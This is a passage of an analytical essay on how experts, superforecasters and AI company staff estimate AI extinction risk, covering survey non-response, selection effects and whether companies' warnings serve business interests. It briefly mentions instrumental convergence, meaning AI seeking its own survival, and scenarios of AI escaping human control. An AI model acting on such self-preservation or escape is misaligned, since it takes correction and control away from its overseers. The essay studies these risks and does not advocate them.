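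The groups differed much more on extinction. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The gap remained even though the participants had months to argue with each other and were offered prizes for persuasive reasoning.

Self-selection is an obvious possible explanation for why the experts and superforecasters disagree. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 42% covers experts of every kind, so the share among AI specialists may be different. It also doesn't show whether the meetups or the worry came first, since someone who is already worried about AI may go to a meetup to find others who are. Selection also affects the forecasters, in the opposite direction. A talented forecaster who concluded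 that AI was likely to kill everyone might well have stopped forecasting elections and gone into AI safety, leaving the less worried forecasters behind.

The estimates may also be unreliable. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers presumably depend less on how the question is asked. But the participants had also seen earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, and the experts may have stayed closer to them than the other participants did.

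In 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a more direct test, bringing together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to spend weeks finding out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. If the worried group had simply seen better evidence, sharing it should have closed this gap. The two groups had fairly similar expectations about the next few years of AI, but seemed to differ more in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments about something that had never happened.

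This suggests that the disagreement comes from temperament, or at least from habits of thought that people had before they saw the evidence. But the organisers had chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with strong opinions are probably the least likely to change their minds. A debate between people with estimates of 2% and 8% might have changed more minds.

Track records haven't settled whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in 2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. The experts had a better record on AI, which counts slightly in their favour, but a person can be right about how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

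These results are now mostly of historical interest because opinions have moved so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey of superforecasters, the public and 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. By spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on how important AI would be, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

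| Forecast in April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters about as much as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Chance that it matters about as much as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Chance that it matters about as much as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Median year for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year in which AI can reliably do eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
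| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Among people who answered the question about importance in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. The superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, which is the opposite of what AI Impacts' theory predicts. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, and a model passed three hours before the survey had closed.

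Once evidence about AI's abilities became plentiful, two groups with very different backgrounds came to agree. This suggests that temperament matters less when there is something to measure, but the same may not hold for extinction, where nobody can collect results until it is too late. The 2026 results don't include a forecast of extinction, so they can't show whether the eightfold gap has closed. The experts were less likely than the superforecasters to expect AI to be good for the country, so some of the old difference in worry may remain.

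### Sempere and Bensinger on who hears the arguments

Selection can also distort which arguments people hear. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had spent years around the AI safety community, made this case in early 2023. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 10%, but thought that estimates of 80% or more came from a lopsided debate. In his view, a small and intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that AI would be dangerous, and no community had put similar effort into arguments that it would not.

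One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christianity by argument. Apologists have an answer to every common objection, partly because far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd will seldom spend years arguing against it professionally. Their objections will sound amateurish, and the safety community will have good answers to them, but this is weak evidence of how strong the objections would be after ten years of work.

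Sempere also drew on an idea from the economist Philip Trammell about arguments with many steps. Suppose 1,000 people hear a five-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those still listening find a flaw and leave. About 328 remain at the end. Everyone who has heard the whole argument believes it, though two-thirds of the people who started do not. Each sceptic's objection also looks eccentric, because four-fifths of the people who considered the step they rejected accepted it.

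This example shows that when people stop studying an argument once they disagree with it, near-universal acceptance among those who have studied it is weak evidence that it is right. The believers may still be honest and sensible. They may also be right, since people who disagree with a sound mathematical proof could stop studying it too.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, replied that Sempere was making too much of this. He argued that every widespread claim has passed through some filter unrelated to its truth. People probably say eleven-syllable sentences slightly more often than twelve-syllable ones, because the shorter ones are easier to say, but nobody concludes that we can't judge whether the longer ones are true. When people have debated a question for decades, he said, selection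 usually means only that a reader must search a little longer for the best arguments on each side.

Bensinger agreed that critics of AI risk had done shallower work, but thought the imbalance mattered less as the debate went on. If one side has ten times as many people looking for arguments, it may have a big advantage in finding the tenth argument but little in finding the thousandth. He also thought social pressure mostly worked against concern about AI risk. Machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, so outside a few small communities people are embarrassed to take the idea seriously.

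Bensinger is right that selection is no reason to stop judging the arguments. Sempere's comparison with apologetics proves less than it seems to, because biologists who argue with creationists also have an answer to every objection, and they are right. The point about embarrassment is also fair, though it probably described most AI researchers better in 2023 than it does today.

But the reply helps only people who can judge the arguments for themselves. Members of the public who defer to experts do so because they can't, and they have little to go on except how many experts believe something and how confident those experts sound. Selection distorts those signals most. Bensinger's assumption that the good objections have already turned up is also doubtful, because the technology has changed so much. Sempere pointed out that many of the original arguments were about imagined systems quite unlike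 the ones companies later built, and critics have had only a few years to study the real ones.

Trammell's example suggests a better source of evidence. Someone could choose capable people at random, pay them to study the whole case whether or not the first step convinced them, and then ask what they thought. If most ended up as worried as safety researchers, self-selection could not explain that worry.

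## What surveys of AI researchers show by employer and by who answers

AI researchers select themselves into a survey twice, first by entering the field and then by choosing to answer. Most of those surveyed don't answer. If those who do are more worried than the rest, or less worried, the results misrepresent the field, a problem called non-response bias. Surveys are still the best way to find out whether company staff and academics disagree about the dangers of AI, since journalists tend to quote the same few famous researchers.

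### Two surveys that seem to disagree

In October 2023, AI Impacts sent a survey to nearly everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each to complete it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working addresses.

The researchers imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Nearly all also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

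| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These estimates are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about control should have produced lower estimates than the general question, but it produced higher ones.

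The following summer, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses and found that only 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The team concluded that most researchers think of AI as a normal technology.

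Half of AI researchers could see a 10% chance of extinction even if only 3% worry about it most. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still name misinformation as their biggest worry because it is already happening. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various dangers deserved, its respondents gave a similar ranking to the London ones. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh out of eleven, ranked by how many people were extremely concerned.

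The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers, because it put alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Together, these five categories could make up as much as 12% of the answers, slightly more than malicious use, the largest single category. Some of these answers, though not all, were clearly about superintelligence.

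For a decision about superintelligence, the probability of extinction matters more than where researchers rank it among their worries. A 10% chance would be a strong reason not to build something, even if extinction were nobody's main worry. The 3% is still useful as evidence that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with the end of the world. Most are optimistic. In London's survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, and 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

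### Two response rates for one survey

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, puts it at 4% in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Both figures are correct, but they count different groups. O'Donovan's team wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers. Of those contacted, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed the 4,260 (4.3%) who finished it and ticked a consent box.

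Grace compares the 4% with AI Impacts' 15%, but the two figures are calculated differently. The 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, and leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work. If we count only people who finished, as a share of all the addresses, the response rate was about 13% for AI Impacts and about 5% for the London team. AI Impacts' rate was still much higher, probably because it paid people and sent more reminders.

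### How far non-response could change the result

Suppose that 15% of researchers reply to a survey, and half of them see at least a 10% risk. These worried respondents are 7.5% of everyone invited. The other 85% of researchers didn't reply, so the true share of worried researchers is

7.5% + 85% × *q*,

where *q* is the share of non-respondents who are worried. If none of them are, the true share is 7.5%. If all of them are, it is 92.5%. Without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey can't narrow the range any further. Inviting ten times as many people would not help either, unless a larger proportion of them replied.

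The same calculation for the London survey's 3% gives a range of about 0.1% to 96%, because fewer than 4% of the people invited answered that question.

The ends of these ranges are unrealistic. The true share would be 7.5% only if every worried researcher replied, along with just 8% of the others. A more useful test is to suppose that worried researchers were somewhat more likely to reply.

| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with others | Worried who reply | Others who reply | True share who are worried |
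|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half as likely | 11.3% | 22.5% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 22.5% | 11.3% | 33% |
| Three times as likely | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Five times as likely | 45% | 9% | 17% |

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, a quarter of the field would still think there was at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. That would be far less than half, but few people would board a plane if a quarter of its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

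The median of 5% is more sensitive to who answered. About 58% of AI Impacts' respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A nine-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't would not be surprising.

### AI Impacts' checks on who answered

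A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by saying in its invitation only that the topic was "the future of AI progress". Nearly everyone who began answering also finished, so few people can have quit because a question about extinction annoyed them. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could have seen only the first three pages, and extinction first appeared on the third.

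Grace's best evidence is that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Safety enthusiasts therefore can't have produced the result by answering in large numbers. But this doesn't rule out the commenter's suspicion, because a researcher who finds the future of AI a silly topic could ignore the email without knowing that the survey included a question about extinction.

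AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, the same as for academics, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the results. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, but their answers were similar to everyone else's. However, this check assumes that the people in industry who replied think like those who didn't, so it can't rule out self-selection within that group.

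Earlier surveys don't show a clear link between response rates and worry. Two of them had higher response rates than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but they found different median estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median was 2% in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which 20% of the researchers invited took part. It was 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

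*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a heavily self-selected group, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, audience members answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Some of the difference may have other causes, since some of the audience may have known little about AI and two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey. Still, if researchers had answered that survey for the same reasons people go to an evening event on AI risk, its median would probably have been much higher than 5%.

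Grace concedes that some non-response bias must remain, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes. If AI Impacts chose those people at random and half of them answered for the higher payment, it could compare their estimates with those of the usual respondents. We would learn more from this than from another large survey, and it would cost much less.

### Funding and framing

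Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both donors to AI safety research, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and argue that the way it asks questions undermines the findings. They say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

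Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. Grace adds that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please donors. This is a fair answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but a weaker one to the worry that people can favour their own side without noticing, as the auditors and sellers' agents did in the experiments on conflicts of interest. AI Impacts' methods protect better against unnoticed bias. It registered its analysis plan in advance, published the anonymised answers, and has kept most questions the same since 2016, so critics can check the work.

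The objection about framing is harder to answer. The same AI Impacts respondents, as a group, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace acknowledges that the forecasts are inconsistent and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

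Another possibility is that people say 5% when they mean something much smaller. Grace thinks this is unlikely, because someone whose real guess was one in a million would presumably enter 0% or 1%. But in the forecasting tournament, members of the public gave far lower estimates as odds than as percentages. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it may not apply to people who are good with numbers. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of AI researchers for odds, although the question would be easy to add.

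Grace's strongest defence of the survey is more modest: its thousands of replies disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Even a badly calibrated 5% estimate is enough to show that, but not to calculate how much risk society would be taking by building a superintelligence.

The London team's question also has a framing problem. It let people name only one worry, so no single worry was likely to get a large share, and even the most common, malicious use, got just 11%. Only 3% of the AI researchers named extinction, but it would be misleading to conclude that the other 97% don't worry about it.

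### Opinion since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' view of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Researchers also seem to have become keener on slowing AI down. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results don't measure a rise from 35% to over 50%. The newer result, like the older ones, should also be checked for non-response.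 If only 15% of the researchers invited had replied, a bare majority among them would be compatible with anything from about 8% to 93% of the field.

Company staff have expressed similar worries in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support the development of tools for slowing automated AI research. But only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the signatures can't show what their colleagues think.

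### Do company staff give different answers?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, company staff and academics gave the same median estimates of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 5% for extinction. If working for an AI company made people play down the danger, we would expect company staff to give lower estimates than academics. Company staff did give a slightly higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 12.75% compared with the academics' 10%.

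The London survey did find that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and almost none named damage to the environment. This fits the idea that people are slower to see problems with their own industry's products, though worrying about hype does little to help a company raise money. Researchers in all sectors were about equally likely to say that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI, so their profession seems to matter more than their employer on that question.

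In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) separated safety researchers from other academics and from industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) replied. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
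| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff gave more relaxed answers than academics on two of these statements and less relaxed answers on the other three. The gaps are small and could easily be chance, since Field's percentages imply that only about 14 respondents said they worked in industry. There were even fewer safety researchers, about eight, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. But their answers to most of the statements differed so much from everyone else's that chance is an unlikely explanation. What people study seems to predict their opinion of the danger much better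 than whether they work for a company or a university.

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety ideas. About 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that this gap in knowledge affects how they judge the risk. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Familiarity may also partly reflect whether someone has friends in the safety community.

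Whichever explanation is right, many AI experts have apparently never studied the main arguments about superintelligence, which weakens the case for deferring to them as a group. In the AI Impacts survey, only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had thought about this a lot gave extinction a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. One could defer only to those who have thought about it a lot, but self-selection is probably strongest among them.

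### Frontier companies and universities

"Industry" in these surveys can include both someone who improves a bank's fraud detection and someone who trains the largest models at OpenAI, though they have very different amounts of money at stake. Surveys reach few people of the second kind. Of the 272 specialists in AI risk who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine worked at a frontier company. Equal medians for industry and academia are therefore weak evidence about the people with the largest conflicts of interest.

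*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about whether AI could take over AI research and improve itself at an accelerating rate. The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

Most of the frontier company staff saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive. The participants who showed little concern about the risks of automated research were also mostly academics. If company money simply made people complacent, we would expect the reverse. Overall, 20 of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

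Participants offered several explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen how fast the systems improved and how earlier objections turned out to be wrong. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of explosive growth risk looking like crackpots, and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. Company staff also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies, which is a form of self-selection. More sceptical participants suspected the companies of exaggerating to please investors.

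The interviews can't show which explanation is right, and several of them probably are. Field and colleagues looked for contrarians and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so their sample doesn't represent either group. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and Claude is made by one of the companies whose staff they interviewed. Only seven participants worked at frontier companies, so a few different choices could have changed the pattern.

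Still, the interviews suggest that company staff and academics could have the same median in the larger survey because two distortions cancel out. A company may attract people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, which would raise its staff's median estimate of catastrophe, and then give them reasons to think the danger is manageable, which would lower it. We can't tell from the surveys whether this happened or there was no distortion at all. To find out, someone would need to ask the same people before they joined a company and again a few years later.

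### The certainty trough

Company staff and academics may also differ in how sure they are. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and found that the most confident were those who managed the programme or depended on the missiles but hadn't made the measurements themselves. Engineers who worked on the guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the official figures. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers also had doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident group is at the bottom of a dip in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

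In AI, the people in the trough would be executives, investors and officials who rely on what researchers tell them. O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and say their survey supports the idea that the researchers closest to the technology are the least certain. The survey is weak evidence for this because it shows that researchers disagree with one another, which they could do even if each were sure of their own opinion. AI Impacts' survey is better evidence that individual researchers are unsure, because 64% of respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

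The interviews are harder to fit to the theory, because the people closest to frontier systems were more confident, at least about the path to automated research. They may have had good reason to be. But a researcher who works on one part of a model has to trust colleagues about the rest, and so may be in the trough on the larger question of where the technology is going. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no researcher has the kind of direct experience that gave the missile engineers their doubts.

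The theory gives listeners a reason to be cautious about a company's choice of spokesperson. A chief executive who tells a legislature that the risks are under control may sincerely be more certain of it than the staff who ran the safety tests. Selling the executive's shares would not remove that difference, but the legislature might hear more doubt if it also asked those staff.

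## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies' interests

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could lead to human extinction. Many critics think these warnings are good for business. If they are right, listeners should adjust company researchers' estimates of the danger down rather than up.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects critics' theories about why AI companies warn of catastrophe, but usefully divides them by motive. Companies might want to advertise the power of their products, distract the public from harm that AI already does, or secure rules that would shut out rivals. Each motive would lead companies to behave differently, so we can compare each theory with what companies have done.

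### Advertising the product's power

Warnings that AI could destroy humanity may also promote it, because a model capable of that could presumably also do a company's accounts. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, calls alarm about superintelligence "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a promoter's claims and adds only that they are bad news. The strongest version of this theory doesn't require anyone to lie. Because people discount a company's boasts about its product, they may find its apparent fear of the product more convincing.

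Some warnings also serve as advertisements. In an essay on AI policy, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's Mythos Preview model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A legislator might read this as a reason to regulate such models, and a bank's head of security as a reason to buy one.

But for years the companies with the most to gain from the AI boom gave very few warnings, whereas we would expect them to give the most if advertising were the main motive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, said that year that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven.

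Sam Altman's warnings faded as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, months before the company existed, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. This fits the narrower theory that warnings help a young company raise money and hire staff but become a nuisance once it has customers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to make AI safe, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, which it probably would not have given to an ordinary start-up.

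A reputation for worrying about AI seems to help with recruitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Critics rarely mention recruitment as a motive for warnings, though it is at least as plausible as using fear to attract customers. However, a company seeking recruits would probably gain more from visible caution than from frightening predictions.

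Whether a warning could help sell AI also depends on what it says. Saying that a model can break into computer systems advertises its power, much as a car maker might boast that its car is dangerously fast. Admitting to an unsolved safety problem is more like saying that the brakes don't work, and seems unlikely to attract customers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made such an admission in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend, and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

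If executives were exaggerating the danger to sell their products, they should also sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers do the opposite, choosing sensible-sounding words for the press and admitting to fear in private. Coxon is a single witness and is himself alarmed, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him that people at Anthropic really believe AI could kill everyone.

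### Drawing attention from present harms

Newspapers and legislatures have limited time, and critics suspect that AI companies would rather they spent it on extinction than on plagiarism or data centres' water use. A hypothetical catastrophe costs a company nothing this year, while losing a copyright case could be expensive. The distraction could arise without anyone planning it, if executives were simply more comfortable discussing the distant future at hearings than answering questions about products they had already released.

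If warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms, people who hear them should worry less about those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments can't show whether such warnings push present harms off a legislature's agenda over several years, which is the more serious version of the complaint.

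The theory also implies that executives would avoid talking about more ordinary harms. But in May 2025 Amodei said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, which draws attention to one of those harms. Warning of extinction is also a risky way to distract people, because anyone who believes the warning has reason to demand much stricter rules than anybody proposes for plagiarism.

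In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) makes a more persuasive complaint that the nearer danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. On this view, whom legislators invite to draft the law matters more than what the public pays attention to.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest companies, shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Irish Times (2026) mentioned his clash with Amodei in a report on Amodei's warnings about engineered plagues and rogue AI.

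Critics with little else in common have charged that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies against their competitors. Ahmed's *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026), in the British newspaper Byline Times, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. The conservative columnist Ann Coulter makes the same charge in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

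Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Anthropic investor, has warned that the safety rules Anthropic favours could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). If he is right, the rules would make his Anthropic shares more valuable, so he has less reason than most critics to exaggerate. But he presumably also has stakes in companies that the rules would burden.

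Doctorow gives the most developed version of the argument that these warnings serve the companies' interests. He argues that customers can easily switch chatbots, so when one company releases a better model, the others must spend billions to catch up. They would all be richer if they agreed to stop, but antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and stopping would leave the market to Chinese models, which he estimates are only four months behind. A slowdown ordered by the government for safety's sake, with protection from Chinese competition, would solve both problems.

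As a made-up example, suppose two companies share $20 billion of yearly revenue. Racing to build better models costs a company $8 billion a year, and holding back costs $2 billion. If only one company races, that company takes $17 billion of the revenue. The table gives one company's profit.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company races | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Company holds back | $1 billion | $8 billion |

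Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, but if a law made both hold back, each would earn four times as much as when both race. Their customers would pay the same for worse models.

However, a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also keep racing and ask the government to slow everyone down, because if it stopped alone, it would lose its customers and the others would carry on. A call for a collective slowdown therefore fits both Doctorow's theory and honest fear. The details of the rules that companies ask for, and how they lobby, are better evidence of their motives.

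Amodei's proposals mostly don't look like a cartel's. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, and independent evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. He also wants the government to be able to block the training of a model, not just its sale. Companies that only wanted to ease competition would need a limit on spending or releases, and would have little use for inspectors.

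He also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. The leading company would lose the most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up.

The evidence on small companies also counts against a simple version of the charge. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should spare smaller companies not at the frontier. California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would face the full rules just as it became a serious competitor, and would have less money than they do to pay for compliance.

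A company that had captured its regulator would probably want a weak national law that overrode stricter state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". How far his position differs from what a captured regulator would offer depends largely on the areas in which he would not let states go further.

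Amodei's position on China fits Doctorow's theory better. He wants the United States to keep its export controls, which limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. He gives security reasons, and they may well be his real ones, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's lowest-priced competitors.

OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit the capture theory well, but it doesn't make the company look sincere either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, in 2024. Perhaps OpenAI welcomes rules that it helped to write and fights the others. That would be ordinary corporate behaviour,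 and close to what Stoller fears.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks all three theories are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. He isn't neutral, since he, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and others wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control.

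Alexander supports his claim about outside experts with AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose mostly academic respondents gave answers much like those of 2023. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is misleading about Hinton, who spent ten years at Google and resigned in 2023 to speak more freely. Bengio is a better example, though he co-founded Element AI, a start-up that ServiceNow bought in 2020. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried about catastrophe.

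Alexander lists Paul Christiano among the people who left the companies, because he left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit. But a month before Alexander's post, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so he is no longer an outsider. He said at the time that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and he may be entirely sincere.

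Companies could be exploiting fear of catastrophe even if outside experts are equally worried. A burglar-alarm company profits from fear of burglary whether or not there are many burglars. Alexander's evidence shows that the companies did not invent the fear, and that listeners don't need to trust the companies to take it seriously. It is weaker evidence about why a particular executive warns of catastrophe.

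Company leaders' past beliefs are stronger evidence. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion among Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate.

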